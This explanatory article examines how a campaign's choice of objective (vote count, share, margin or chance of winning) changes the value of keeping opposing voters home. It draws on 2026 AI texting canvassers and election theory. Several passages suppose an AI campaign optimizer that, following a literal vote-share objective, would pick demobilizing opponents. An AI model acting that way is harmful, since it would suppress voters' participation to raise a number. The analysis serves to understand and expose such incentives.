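# Which election objectives reward a campaign for lowering its opponents' turnout

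## What a campaign optimizer can do and what it may be told to maximize

An election campaign tries to change how people vote and, where voting is voluntary, whether they vote at all. A candidate can therefore gain on a rival by collecting more votes or by reducing the rival's votes, even if the voters the rival loses simply stay home. How much the candidate benefits when an opposing voter stays home depends on whether the campaign is trying to maximize its number of votes, its share of the vote, its margin of victory or its chance of winning. These four objectives would be equivalent if everyone voted.

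A *campaign optimizer* is any person, program or AI agent that picks campaign actions to raise a stated numerical goal, called its *objective*. This definition includes a campaign manager who ranks her options by forecast vote share and takes the top one, as well as a program that does the ranking for her. Both need a set of actions to choose from, a forecast of how each would affect the vote, and a number by which to rank the forecasts.

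Campaigns have had some form of voter forecasting for two decades. Sara Fagen, who worked on George W. Bush's 2004 presidential campaign, told a Harvard audience that its algorithm predicted who would be a supporter and who needed persuading, wherever those people lived. Earlier campaigns had worked precinct by precinct, according to Harvard Gazette's *You like Ike*. After sorting voters, a campaign must still decide how to approach them and then carry out that decision, and AI has begun to take over some of the last step.

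### AI canvassers in the 2026 midterms

The campaign tools closest to an AI optimizer in the 2026 US midterms were text-message canvassers, programs that use large language models to text with voters on a campaign's behalf. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that a campaign usually supplies approved material and a vendor instructs the program in how to engage voters, after which the program can hold thousands of conversations a day.

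The vendors are mostly small firms. Convos helped 10 campaigns in 2025 and had reached roughly half of its 2026 target of more than 100 when its co-founder, Tom Carroll, spoke to NPR for KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI*. Vector Political, a Democratic firm, says it trained its agent in deep canvassing, a technique that relies on long, sympathetic listening. Hindustan Times' *AI is disrupting the art of campaigning* reports that Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, paid $170,000 to a third company, Daisychain. Nobody seems to know how many campaigns used such tools, and vendors told KERA News that their clients were not keen on going public.

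Campaigns send many of these texts but get few conversations from them. Vector reported over 3 million texts and over 35,000 conversations to CBS News, or a little more than one conversation per hundred texts. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for the House in West Virginia, sent 23,000 texts and got about 400 conversations, or 1.7%. The best-documented case is the April 2026 election for a seat on Wisconsin's Supreme Court. An outside group, Defend Our Courts, used Convos to text more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided, and a little over 10,000 responded, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). All these figures come from the firms and campaigns themselves, and they do not show that the conversations moved votes, although controlled experiments suggest that chatbots can shift opinions. Chris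 Taylor, whom Defend Our Courts supported, won easily and might well have won without the group's help.

A campaign controls what information the agent uses. Carroll told CBS News that a client loads in its website, speeches and press releases, and that the agent discusses only that information. For Wisconsin, Convos trained its product on Taylor's voting history, her policy positions and the election details that voters asked about, according to Deseret News (2026). At least with Vector's agent, a campaign can also choose between informing people and trying to change their minds. It can also keep staff involved in the conversations. Mitchell (2026), in *aKillion & Subtext launch AI texting tool for campaigns*, describes a rival product that answers in the candidate's voice but passes sensitive or complex exchanges to human staff.

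Accounts differ on whether a human or the AI starts the conversation. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, told KERA News that in almost all cases a human writes and sends the first text, and the AI joins in once somebody replies. Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* reports that Convos' agent sends the opening texts itself. The accounts may describe different products or different moments. Neither describes an agent that decides on its own which voters are worth contacting, which a full optimizer would have to do.

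Parsi's campaign received every individual chat, with a summary and an alignment score for each. Convos scores each person from 0 to 100, where 0 means that the person despises the candidate and 100 means that the person is fully on board and motivated to work for the campaign. Carroll says campaigns can use the score to decide whom to engage further and whom to leave alone. Parsi instead used it to find and phone people who strongly disagreed with him, according to the tool.

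There is no report that anyone told these agents to maximize votes, vote share, margin or the chance of winning. The vendors describe a body of approved material, a conversational manner and a score that goes back to the client. Defend Our Courts plainly wanted Taylor to win, but it could want that without giving software a number to raise. A vendor may have written an electoral objective into an agent's instructions without mentioning it to a reporter, but there is no evidence of that, and the calculations that follow do not assume it.

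The 0-to-100 score would be a poor match for any of the four objectives. Someone who despises the candidate scores 0 whether she votes or stays home, so the score leaves out whether opponents vote, which is what distinguishes the four objectives. The campaign can use the score to list likely opponents, and it decides what to do with the list.

Forecasting tools developed alongside the canvassers. Republican strategists used a platform called Aaru, which builds AI agents to stand in for an area's voters, and polled these agents or tested advertisements on them (Axios, *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI*, 2026). By 2026, campaigns could buy both software that tries to influence voters and software that predicts how they will react. Combining the two and giving them a numerical electoral goal would produce an AI campaign optimizer, though nobody has reported a campaign doing this.

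Strategists expect more by the 2028 presidential election. Doug Sosnik, a former White House political director, told the same Harvard audience that it would be "the first AI campaign". Fagen said a campaign will eventually press a button and send 20 million people 20 million different campaigns, though "probably not in '28". In NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist in Texas, predicts that consultants will use data from 2026 to aim AI-generated advertisements at specific individuals.

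Forecasts from people in the industry deserve some skepticism. The Wesleyan Media Project estimates that advertisers spent at least $187 million on AI-generated spots in the midterms, more than 90% of it in support of Republicans, and NHPR notes that many of those candidates lost. But the scenario Fagen describes raises the question of what the software is told to maximize, even if its messages turn out to be no more persuasive than today's. No staff can read 20 million campaigns, so the software would choose whom to encourage, whom to argue with and whom to discourage, according to whatever number its owners had asked it to raise.

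### Votes, abstentions and three actions

The arithmetic assumes a contest with two candidates, in which each eligible person votes for the optimizer's candidate, votes for the rival, or abstains. *Own votes* (A) are votes for the optimizer's candidate, *opposing votes* (B) are votes for the rival, and *abstentions* are the eligible population minus A and B. Real elections also have minor candidates and spoiled ballots, but leaving them out simplifies the arithmetic.

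*Mobilizing* means getting a supporter to vote who would otherwise have stayed home. *Persuading* means getting an opposing voter to switch sides. *Demobilizing* means causing an opposing voter to stay home, by any means. The table shows the effect of each action on one person.

| Action | Own votes (A) | Opposing votes (B) | Abstentions | Votes cast (A + B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobilize one supporter | +1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
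| Persuade one opposing voter | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Demobilize one opposing voter | 0 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

Persuading one person has the same effect on A and B as mobilizing one person and demobilizing another. Of the three actions, only persuasion leaves turnout unchanged.

These definitions depend on what the person would otherwise have done, which a campaign can only guess. An "undecided" voter in Wisconsin who votes for Taylor after a conversation with the bot counts as persuaded if they would otherwise have voted for Taylor's opponent, and as mobilized if they would have stayed home. The text message may have been the same in both cases.

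Demobilizing includes both lawful acts, such as a truthful attack that leaves the rival's supporters unenthusiastic, and unlawful ones, such as threats. The arithmetic is the same for both. *Voter suppression* is a narrower term for demobilizing people who have the right to vote by hindering, deceiving or intimidating them.

### Four objectives and an exchange rate

An optimizer of *vote count* tries to make A as large as possible. It has no other concern.

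An optimizer of *vote share* tries to raise the campaign's votes as a fraction of all votes cast, s = A / (A + B). "Share" can also mean the *eligible share*, which is the campaign's votes divided by the number of people entitled to vote. The two can differ a great deal when turnout is low, and "our share of the electorate" could mean either.

An optimizer of *margin* tries to raise A − B, the campaign's own votes minus opposing votes. Americans also call this difference the plurality. News reports usually give the margin in points, which is the same difference divided by votes cast. Here, margin means a number of votes unless the word "points" appears.

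An optimizer of the *probability of winning* tries to maximize the chance that A exceeds B. It gains nothing from a larger margin once victory is certain, or from a smaller loss once defeat is certain. Unlike the other three objectives, this one makes sense only while the totals are uncertain, so its value can't be read off a final tally.

To compare the four, it helps to put one question to each. How many additional own votes is one fewer opposing vote worth? The answer is the *exchange rate*, r:

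r = (gain in the objective when B falls by 1) ÷ (gain in the objective when A rises by 1)

If r is 0, the optimizer gains nothing when an opposing voter stays home. If r is ½, two fewer votes for the rival are worth as much as one more vote for its own candidate. If r is 1, one fewer vote for the rival is worth as much as one more for its own candidate, and if r is above 1, keeping an opposing voter home is worth more than bringing a supporter to the polls.

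The rate r determines the relative values of all three actions. If mobilizing one person is worth 1, demobilizing one person is worth r, and persuading one person is worth 1 + r, because persuasion both adds a vote for the campaign and removes one from an opponent. These values are exact when each extra vote is worth the same as the last, and otherwise a good approximation for small changes. Under some objectives, r depends on how many votes each side already has, so it can change during a campaign.

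Few people set the exchange rate r deliberately. A consultant who asks for "the best possible vote share" is probably not thinking about the rival's supporters, but the request still fixes a value for r, and an optimizer that follows the request literally will act on that value.

### The running example

The calculations use a small contest with 2,000 eligible voters. As things stand, 600 of them will vote for the optimizer's candidate, 400 will vote for the rival, and 1,000 will abstain. The candidate therefore has a vote count of 600, a vote share of 60%, an eligible share of 30% and a margin of 200 votes, or 20 points.

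The optimizer can afford exactly one of these actions, and all three cost the same:

- mobilize 30 supporters who would otherwise abstain;
- persuade 18 opposing voters to switch sides;
- keep 35 opposing voters home.

The numbers are invented and are not estimates of how hard each action is in practice. The example assumes that persuasion costs the most per person, so the budget reaches only 18 people. If the same budget could reach 30 people with any of the three actions, persuasion would do at least as well as the other two under all four objectives, and the campaign could always choose it.

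This information is enough to maximize vote count, vote share or margin. Maximizing the probability of winning also requires an estimate of how wrong the forecast might be. If the forecast of 600 to 400 is exactly right, the candidate wins whichever action the optimizer picks, even if it picks none, so the choice can matter only to the extent that the forecast might be wrong.

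## What one fewer opposing vote is worth under vote count, vote share and vote margin

A campaign that maximizes vote count considers only A, the candidate's own votes. A does not change when an opposing voter stays home, so the gain is 0 and r = 0. Persuasion is then worth 1 + r = 1, the same as mobilization, because the vote the rival loses adds nothing to the candidate's count.

The margin in votes, A − B, rises by 1 when the rival loses a vote and by 1 when the candidate gains one, so r = 1 whether the candidate is ahead, tied or far behind. Persuading one of the rival's voters to switch to the candidate does both, so it raises the margin by 2.

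Vote share takes more work, and the answer is less obvious.

### Share of votes cast

Opposing votes are in the denominator of s = A / (A + B), so a candidate's share rises when they fall, even if her own vote count doesn't change. If one opposing voter stays home in the running example, the share goes from 600/1,000 to 600/999, a rise of 0.060 percentage points. If one more supporter votes instead, it goes to 601/1,001, a rise of 0.040 points. Losing one opposing vote therefore raises this candidate's share about one and a half times as much as gaining one vote.

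The general formula comes from the same two subtractions. Write N for the votes cast, A + B.

- One fewer opposing vote raises the share by A/(N − 1) − A/N, which simplifies to A / [N(N − 1)].
- One more own vote raises it by (A + 1)/(N + 1) − A/N, which simplifies to B / [N(N + 1)].

Dividing the gain from the lost opposing vote by the gain from the new own vote gives (A/B) × (N + 1)/(N − 1). The last factor is 1,001/999 in the running example and even closer to 1 in a large electorate, so it can be dropped:

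r = A/B = s/(1 − s)

A candidate's vote share rises exactly when A/B, the ratio of the candidate's votes to the rival's, rises, and that ratio depends on the percentage change in each total. If the candidate has 600 votes and the rival has 400, one vote is 0.17% of the candidate's total and 0.25% of the rival's. A front-runner's share therefore rises more when the rival loses one vote than when the front-runner gains one.

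At 50% of the vote, r is 1, and a campaign maximizing vote share values the three actions just as one maximizing margin does. r rises to 1.5 at 60%, 2.33 at 70% and 9 at 90%, and falls to 0.67 at 40% and 0.11 at 10%. The front-runner, who least needs the help, also gains more in absolute terms from lower opposing turnout. With 1,000 votes cast, one fewer opposing vote adds about 0.06 percentage points to the share of a candidate on 60% and about 0.04 to that of a candidate on 40%.

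Each opposing voter a campaign keeps home also makes the next one worth more. If the leader in the running example keeps 35 opposing voters home, r rises from 1.5 to 600/365, or about 1.64.

Persuading an opponent still helps a campaign more than any other change in a single voter's behavior. Under vote share, it is worth 1 + A/B mobilized supporters, which equals 1/(1 − s), or 2.5 at a 60% share. Dividing r by that figure shows that demobilizing one opponent is worth s times as much as persuading one, or three fifths as much at 60%. Under the margin in votes, it is always worth half as much.

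In a two-way race, maximizing the margin in points leads to the same choices as maximizing vote share. The margin in points is (A − B)/(A + B). The candidate's share is s and the rival's is 1 − s, so the margin equals 2s − 1, which increases with s. Both objectives therefore have the same r of A/B. For a candidate on 60%, r is 1.5 when the campaign maximizes its margin in points and 1 when it maximizes its margin in votes.

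| Objective | Formula | r | r at 40% | r at 50% | r at 60% | Value of persuading one voter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote count | A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Margin in votes | A − B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Share of votes cast | A/(A + B) | A/B | 0.67 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 + A/B |
| Margin in points | (A − B)/(A + B) | A/B | 0.67 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 + A/B |

The percentages are shares of votes cast, and the last column takes one mobilized supporter as its unit.

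### Solving the running example

The table shows what each of the three affordable actions does for the leader.

| Action | Own votes | Opposing votes | Margin in votes | Share of votes cast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 400 | 200 | 60.0% |
| Mobilize 30 | **630** | 400 | 230 | 61.2% |
| Persuade 18 | 618 | 382 | **236** | 61.8% |
| Demobilize 35 | 600 | 365 | 235 | **62.2%** |

For the same candidate, budget and forecast, the best action is different under each objective. It is mobilizing under vote count, persuading under vote margin, and demobilizing opponents under vote share. Demobilizing is the only one of the three that wins the candidate no votes.

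The margin optimizer only narrowly prefers persuasion. If the budget had been enough to keep 36 opponents from voting, demobilizing would have tied with persuading, and at 37 it would have been the better choice. Each absent opponent adds one vote to the margin, so a campaign maximizing its margin will demobilize opponents when doing so adds more votes to the margin than spending the same money on other actions.

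Now suppose the trailing campaign has the same three options. It starts with 400 votes against 600.

| Action | Own votes | Opposing votes | Margin in votes | Share of votes cast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 600 | −200 | 40.0% |
| Mobilize 30 | **430** | 600 | −170 | 41.7% |
| Persuade 18 | 418 | 582 | **−164** | **41.8%** |
| Demobilize 35 | 400 | 565 | −165 | 41.5% |

A campaign maximizing vote count or vote margin makes the same choices as before. For one maximizing vote share, demobilizing opponents was the best option when it led but is the worst when it trails. The other two actions tie at the exchange rate, since 18 persuaded voters at 1.67 each and 30 mobilized supporters at 1 each both come to 30. The exact shares are 41.80% for persuasion and 41.75% for mobilization. Persuasion does slightly better because each extra mobilized supporter enlarges the total and so raises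 the share by slightly less than the one before.

The share optimizer switches to demobilizing when the race is close to even. With these three options and 1,000 votes cast, it mobilizes if its candidate has 381 votes or fewer, persuades from 383 to 496, and demobilizes from 497 upward. At 382, mobilizing and persuading tie. A small movement in the polls can therefore change what the optimizer does, even if no voter has become easier to persuade or discourage.

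### When the people who stay home support both sides

So far, every voter kept home has backed the opponent. But anything that keeps a whole group home will usually keep some of the candidate's own supporters home too. Let g be the fraction of those kept home who back the opponent.

The margin rises by 1 for each opposing voter in the group who stays home and falls by 1 for each supporter who does, so it rises overall if more than half the group are opponents (g > ½).

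Vote share follows the logic of averages. Taking a group out of a population raises the population's average whenever the group's own average is lower. The candidate's share within the group is 1 − g, and her share overall is s. So her share of the vote rises if 1 − g is below s, or

g > 1 − s

If a leading candidate has 60% of the vote, lower turnout in a group raises that candidate's vote share when more than 40% of the group's voters are opponents. This rule is exact for groups of any size.

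If 100 voters stay home, 55 of them supporters of the leader and 45 of the rival, the result goes from 600–400 to 545–355. The leader loses more votes than the rival, and her margin falls from 200 to 190, but her share rises from 60% to 60.6% (545/900). An optimizer that maximizes vote share would score this as an improvement.

A campaign that maximizes vote share would also reject some turnout drives that widen its lead. Suppose its candidate is ahead 600 to 400, and a drive would bring out 100 new voters who split 55 to 45 in her favor. She would win by 210 votes instead of 200, but her share would fall from 60% to 59.5%. The campaign should therefore oppose general get-out-the-vote work among people who favor its candidate, if their support for her is below her current share.

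The threshold is higher for a trailing candidate. A candidate on 40% gains share only if more than 60% of the absent voters are opponents, which is a higher proportion than a candidate needs to gain margin. A candidate on 90% gains share if more than 10% of the absent voters are opponents.

A campaign gains from a mixed group's absence when g exceeds 1/(1 + r), where r is the exchange rate. For vote margin, r is 1 and the threshold is ½. For vote count, r is 0 and the threshold is 1, which no group can exceed, so a campaign maximizing its vote count never gains from anyone's absence.

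### What the share is a share of

All of this holds when "vote share" means the share of votes cast. The answer can be quite different if the share is calculated with another denominator.

An opposing voter who stays home is still one of the 2,000 people eligible to vote, so the leader's eligible share does not change and r = 0. Mobilizing raises that share to 31.5%, persuading raises it to 30.9%, and demobilizing leaves it at 30.0%. A vote-count optimizer would rank the three actions in the same order, because the eligible share is the vote count divided by a constant.

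Researchers do not all use "vote share" in the same way. In *Costly Voting in the Hotelling–Downs Model*, Wolf and Meir (2026) study two candidates who choose positions on a line while each voter weighs the gain from voting against a personal cost. They define a candidate's "vote share" as a fraction of the whole electorate, so the two candidates' shares add up to turnout and not to 100%. In one of their examples, the shares are 0.2125 and 0.1625, so turnout is 37.5% and the leader's vote share in the usual sense, her share of votes cast, is 56.7%. For her, r is 0 if she maximizes her share of the electorate and 1.31 if she maximizes her share of votes cast. Anyone applying a theorem about vote-share maximizers should check which definition it uses.

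An objective based on the share of registered voters can still reward a campaign for shrinking the register. Suppose that 1,600 of the 2,000 eligible people in the running example are registered, so the leader's 600 votes are 37.5% of registered voters. If an opposing voter stays home but remains registered, her share doesn't change and r = 0, as with the eligible share. But if 100 people who would not have voted for her drop off the register, her share rises to 600/1,500, or 40%. With the register intact, she would need 40 more votes to reach 40%.

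The share of registered voters rises by the same amount whether the 100 people are wrongly removed opposing voters, people who never vote, or people who died last year and whose names belong off the list. A campaign that adopts this measure because it does not reward opponents' abstention is therefore using one that rewards their removal from the rolls.

### A general form with the exchange rate written in

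Vote count and margin turn out to be two settings of one formula. Wolf and Meir give each candidate the objective

U = own votes − β × opposing votes

and call β the candidate's *competitiveness*. One fewer opposing vote raises U by β and one more own vote raises it by 1, so β is simply the exchange rate r under another name. A β of 0 gives vote count, or equivalently the eligible share. A β of 1 gives the margin. Anyone who writes down an objective in this form has to choose the value of an absent opponent openly.

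Wolf and Meir also write the same objective as a mixture of turnout and margin:

U = (1 − β)/2 × votes cast + (1 + β)/2 × margin

For the leader in the running example with β at 0, this is half the turnout of 1,000 plus half the margin of 200, which equals her vote count of 600. When β is below 1, the candidate benefits from higher turnout at a given margin, and when β is exactly 1, the turnout term disappears.

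Wolf and Meir consider values of β only up to 1, but a front-runner who maximizes her share of votes cast has a higher one. For small changes, her β is effectively A/B, which is 1.5 when she has 60% of the vote. The formula then puts a weight of −¼ on votes cast and +1¼ on the margin, so she would accept a margin one vote smaller in return for anything more than five fewer votes cast. Losing 55 supporters and 45 opponents reduced the leader's margin by 10 votes and the total by 100, so by this standard she came out ahead.

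The value of β also determines whether side effects on the rival's turnout matter. In Wolf and Meir's model, a candidate can bring out abstaining supporters by moving away from the centre, because voters on both sides have more reason to turn out when the platforms differ more. The candidate can ignore the rival's additional votes if β is 0, but if β is 1, each of them cancels one of her own.

### Full turnout and the older confusion

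These objectives can all recommend different actions, but people treat them as one, in large part because much of the theory began with models in which everybody votes.

Suppose all E eligible people vote, so that B = E − A. The vote count is A, the vote share is A/E, and the margin is 2A − E. All three increase with A, so an optimizer will rank its options identically under each. The value of β doesn't matter either, as Wolf and Meir point out, because U becomes (1 + β)A − βE, which also increases with A. With no abstainers to mobilize and nobody able to stay home, a campaign can only persuade. The exchange rate is still defined, but no choice depends on it. Once people can abstain, B can fall while A stays the same, and the objectives can rank options differently.

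Anthony Downs, whose *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957) shaped the modern study of party competition, often wrote as though the objectives were the same. Hinich and Ordeshook (1970), in *Plurality Maximization vs Vote Maximization*, collected examples of this from Downs and others. Downs wrote that "each party seeks to receive more votes than any other", which is a statement about plurality (the margin in votes), and concluded from it that governments maximize votes. Gerald Garvey said that parties maximize votes, then analysed parties that maximize plurality. Gordon Tullock started from the rule that the party with the most votes takes control, then analysed parties that maximize their own total.

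Downs at one point tried to separate the two, treating plurality as the right goal in a single-member district and vote count as the right goal under proportional representation with many parties. The exchange rate suggests that he was nearly right about the second. Proportional systems generally award seats by share of votes cast, so r is s/(1 − s) rather than the 0 that vote count implies. Vote count is therefore a fair approximation for a party on 10%, where r is only 0.11, but a poor one for a party on 45%, where r is 0.82.

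Nearly all later theorists had assumed that candidates maximize plurality, so Hinich and Ordeshook asked whether this assumption affected what candidates do. In one version of their model, voters and two candidates have positions on a left–right line, with more voters at the centre than anywhere else. Each voter prefers the nearer candidate but abstains if that candidate is more than a fixed distance away.

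Consider a candidate on the left who takes a small step toward the centre. She gains voters at the midpoint between the two platforms, who used to prefer her rival. She loses voters at the far-left edge of her support, who now find her too distant and stay home. The midpoint moves only half as far as she does, so her change in votes per unit of movement is

½ × (density of voters at the midpoint) − (density of voters at her outer edge)

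where density means the number of voters per unit of the line. If she maximizes votes, she stops when there are half as many voters at her edge as at the midpoint. If she maximizes plurality, each midpoint voter counts twice, because the rival loses what she gains. The ½ becomes 1. Since the centre is more crowded than the edge, the step always pays, and she keeps going until she meets her rival in the middle.

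In an invented example, the line runs from −1 to 1, the density of voters falls in a straight line from its peak at 0 to zero at both ends, and voters abstain if the nearer candidate is more than 0.4 away. Vote maximizers settle at −0.1 and 0.1, and each receives votes from 37.5% of the electorate. Plurality maximizers both settle at 0 and receive 32% each. They would both get more votes if they moved apart, but neither can increase its margin by moving alone. If voters tolerated a distance of 0.5 or more, vote maximizers would also settle at 0, so the choice of objective matters here only if voters abstain at shorter distances. In Wolf and Meir's model, where voters abstain for a different reason, candidates who care more about the margin also stand closer together.

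Other theorists have looked for conditions under which the objectives agree even when people can abstain. In *Equilibrium Equivalence with J Candidates and N Voters*, Patty (1999) reports his earlier proof that expected plurality, expected vote share and the probability of victory lead to the same best responses in a two-candidate election, with or without abstention. The proof assumes that voters are statistically identical, meaning that a candidate who knows the platforms considers every voter equally likely to support her.

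Identical voters are not enough by themselves to make the objectives equivalent, though. Suppose one platform gives each of 1,000 identical voters a 50% chance of supporting the candidate and a 30% chance of supporting her rival, while another makes the chances 45% and 10%. The first platform gives her more expected votes (500 against 450), but the second gives her a larger expected margin (350 against 200). The equivalence must therefore rest on some further restriction on how abstention responds to platforms. According to its abstract, *Equivalence of Objectives in Two Candidate Elections* (Patty 2002) takes a more guarded position, giving sufficient conditions for the objectives to agree and counterexamples to two well-known claims that they do. A campaign deciding whether to spend money on lowering opponents' turnout should not count on meeting such conditions, because its options differ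 in who abstains.

### Three candidates

With a third candidate, the value of one fewer opposing vote can depend on which rival loses it. Suppose the optimizer's candidate has 450 votes, her strongest rival has 350 and a third candidate has 200.

Vote count still gives r = 0 for both rivals. Under vote share, r is 450/550, or 0.82, whichever rival loses the vote, because each rival vote adds 1 to the denominator. *Spatial Models of Political Competition Under Plurality Rule* (Osborne, 1995) uses the standard definition of vote margin for several candidates, which is a candidate's own votes minus those of her largest rival. On that definition, r is 1 if the strongest rival loses the vote and 0 if the third candidate does, as long as the rivals' order does not change.

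| Objective | r when the strongest rival loses a vote | r when the third candidate loses a vote |
|---|---|---|
| Vote count | 0 | 0 |
| Margin in votes | 1 | 0 |
| Share of votes cast | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Margin in points | 1.22 | 0.11 |

With a third candidate, the margin in points no longer equals twice the vote share minus 1. That formula gives −10% for the candidate with 45%, who leads by 10 points. If m is the lead over the strongest rival as a fraction of all votes cast, r is (1 + m)/(1 − m) for that rival's votes and m/(1 − m) for the third candidate's. Removing one of the third candidate's votes raises m a little because the same lead is divided by a smaller total.

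In a three-way race, if a voter moves from the strongest rival to the third candidate, the optimizer's margin rises by 1, just as it would if that voter had stayed home. Her vote count and vote share do not change. A margin optimizer, unlike a share optimizer, will therefore value building up a spoiler.

In a three-way race, the objectives can conflict even at full turnout. Suppose all 1,000 people vote, and the leading candidate's change of platform would turn a 450–350–200 result into 460–470–70. Her vote count and share would both rise, but she would lose the election. Osborne points out that, in general, maximizing votes is inconsistent with preferring a win to a defeat when there are more than two candidates.

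## Probability of winning a single contest

A losing candidate normally gets no part of the office, however large her vote share, so the probability of winning is a natural objective for a campaign. Under this objective, an opposing voter's absence is usually worth the same to the campaign as it is under vote margin.

Suppose the campaign forecasts a margin of μ votes. The actual margin will be μ + e, where e is the forecasting error, and the candidate wins if μ + e is above zero. If the campaign's actions don't affect the distribution of e, it can improve its chances only by raising μ. The exchange rate is therefore the same as for vote margin, r = 1, whether the candidate is ahead or behind and whatever the shape of that distribution.

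The two objectives do differ in how much a vote is worth. To a margin optimizer, every extra vote has the same value. To an optimizer of win probability, an extra vote is valuable only if the contest might be close enough for that vote to decide it. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the chance of winning is

P = Φ(μ/σ)

where Φ(x) is the fraction of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The table sets σ at 3 points.

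| Expected lead | Chance of winning | Gain from one more point of margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% | 13.1 percentage points |
| 3 points | 84.1% | 6.7 |
| 6 points | 97.7% | 1.3 |
| 9 points | 99.87% | 0.09 |
| 12 points | 99.997% | 0.002 |

At a lead of exactly 12 points, the chance of winning rises at a rate of about 0.005 percentage points per point of margin. That rate drops so quickly that increasing the lead from 12 to 13 points adds only about half that amount. One more point raises a tied candidate's chance of winning by over 5,000 times as much as it does for a candidate who leads by 12.

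A closer race raises the value of all three actions together. A campaign has far more reason to keep an opposing voter home in a tied race than when it has a safe lead, but it also has far more reason to mobilize a supporter. In the running example, with a lead of 200 votes and a standard deviation of 30, the leader's chance of losing is below one in 10 billion. An optimizer that ranked the three actions by probability of winning would still choose to persuade 18 voters, because that gives the largest margin, but the choice would make no practical difference.

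### Six objectives and a condition on forecasting error

The result that r = 1 depends on the assumption that the campaign's actions do not affect the forecasting error. Aranson, Hinich and Ordeshook stated this assumption explicitly in *Election Goals and Strategies* (1974), which compares six objectives. Three are to maximize a candidate's expected plurality, her proportion of the expected vote or her expected number of votes. The other three are to maximize the probability that her plurality, her proportion or her number of votes exceeds a chosen level. In a two-candidate contest, winning means having a plurality above zero.

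Maximizing expected plurality is equivalent to maximizing the probability of exceeding a given plurality if the candidate's forecasting error is independent of every candidate's strategy. Under the same condition, maximizing expected votes is equivalent to maximizing the probability of reaching a fixed number of votes.

Their abstract reports no such match for vote share, and there is reason not to expect one. If the errors in A and B are fixed in votes, an error of 30 votes is a larger fraction of a small turnout than of a large one, so the error in the share depends on how many people vote. In a two-candidate race, getting more than half the vote means having a positive margin, so a campaign that maximizes its chance of exceeding 50% has r = 1, while one that maximizes its expected share has an r of about A/B.

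The condition on errors cannot hold everywhere. Vote proportions must lie between 0 and 1, so the distribution of errors has to change shape for a candidate near either limit. Aranson and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and suggest leaving such candidates out. Patty (2004), in *Generic Difference of Expected Vote Share and Probability of Victory Maximization*, calls the assumption untenable because of these limits. That objection matters little in a race near 50%, where the limits are far away. It seems more worrying that a campaign able to change who votes may also change how uncertain the result is.

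### What Patty proved about platforms

Patty's own results start from assumptions about voters and derive forecasting errors from them. He proved that the objectives of maximizing vote share, plurality and the probability of victory agree when voters are statistically identical. In a 1999 summary, he described the proof as also covering elections with abstention. *Plurality and Probability of Victory* (Patty 2000) limits it to two-candidate elections in which everyone votes, and gives a counterexample with abstention. His model also requires voters to decide independently once they know the platforms.

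In such an election, a platform affects the result only through the probability p that any given voter supports the candidate. Her expected vote share is p and her expected plurality per voter is 2p − 1. Her chance of winning a majority also rises with p, so the platform with the highest p is best under all three objectives.

Even at full turnout, the result can fail if voters differ. Patty (2001), in *Voting Games with Incomplete Information*, gives an example with three voters, each of whom has a 50% chance of supporting the candidate. She can switch to a platform that almost certainly loses her the first voter but raises her chance with each of the others to just under 75%. Her expected vote would fall slightly below 1.5, so she would not switch if she were maximizing expected votes or margin. But her chance of winning would rise to nearly 9/16, or 56%, because she needs only the other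 two voters. In a version with many voters, where she gives up just under half the electorate, her chance of winning approaches 61%.

This example contradicts Melvin Hinich's 1977 claim that maximizing the expected vote and maximizing the chance of victory are the same thing in large electorates. Hinich reasoned that the total of many independent votes is close to normally distributed around its expected value. But a platform can also change the spread of that distribution, as it does in Patty's example.

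The 2004 paper examines how common such disagreements are. Suppose a candidate's platform maximizes her expected vote share. A small change to it would gain her as much support among some voters as it would lose among others. For the platform to maximize her chance of winning too, these gains and losses must also cancel when each voter is weighted by the probability that his vote would be pivotal, meaning it would make or break a tie.

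Those weights usually differ. If three voters support the candidate with probabilities of 60%, 70% and 90%, their chances of being pivotal are 34%, 42% and 46%. One extra percentage point of support from the third voter adds 0.46 points to the candidate's chance of winning, while one from the first adds 0.34. A campaign maximizing expected vote share would value the two gains in support equally. Patty proves that a platform that meets the conditions for maximizing vote share almost never also meets those for maximizing win probability. "Almost never" is a technical term here, similar to saying that a number drawn at random from a line will almost never be exactly 1. He also observes that a truthful poll of voting intentions is enough to calculate expected vote share, but not necessarily the probability of winning.

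These theorems concern candidates who choose platforms. The 2004 proof assumes that everyone votes, although Patty conjectures that abstention would make equivalence even rarer. The proof also shows that two optima differ but not by how much, and a candidate might lose almost nothing by using the wrong one. A campaign choosing among a few actions with different effects on turnout needs to know the size of the difference and must calculate it separately.

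### When lower turnout also lowers uncertainty

Patty's counterexample with abstention, which he credits to John Duggan, shows that turnout can affect a candidate's chance of winning even if her expected margin stays the same. The example again has three identical voters who act independently. Under one platform, each voter supports the candidate with probability 8%, supports her rival with probability 2%, and otherwise abstains. Under another, everyone votes, and the probabilities are 53% and 47%. Her expected lead is 0.06 votes per voter in both cases, but if ties are decided by lot, her chance of winning is 58.1% under the first platform and 54.5% under the second. Patty points out that a candidate who has only these two platforms to choose from and wants to maximize her chance of winning has an incentive to reduce turnout.

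Lower turnout helps her because chance is less likely to overturn her lead when fewer votes are cast. The standard deviation of the margin falls from 1.73 votes to 0.54. The effect persists with 300 such voters, where the normal approximation gives her a chance of winning above 99.9% at low turnout and about 85% at full turnout.

A trailing candidate, by contrast, is worse off when both sides lose the same number of voters. In a closer version of the running example, the candidate leads by 505 votes to 495, and the standard deviation of the margin is 30 votes, or 3% of votes cast. If 50 people from each side stay home, the standard deviation is still 3% of votes cast, so it falls to 27 votes. The expected margin is still 10, but the leader's chance of winning rises from 63.1% to 64.4%, and her rival's falls by the same amount.

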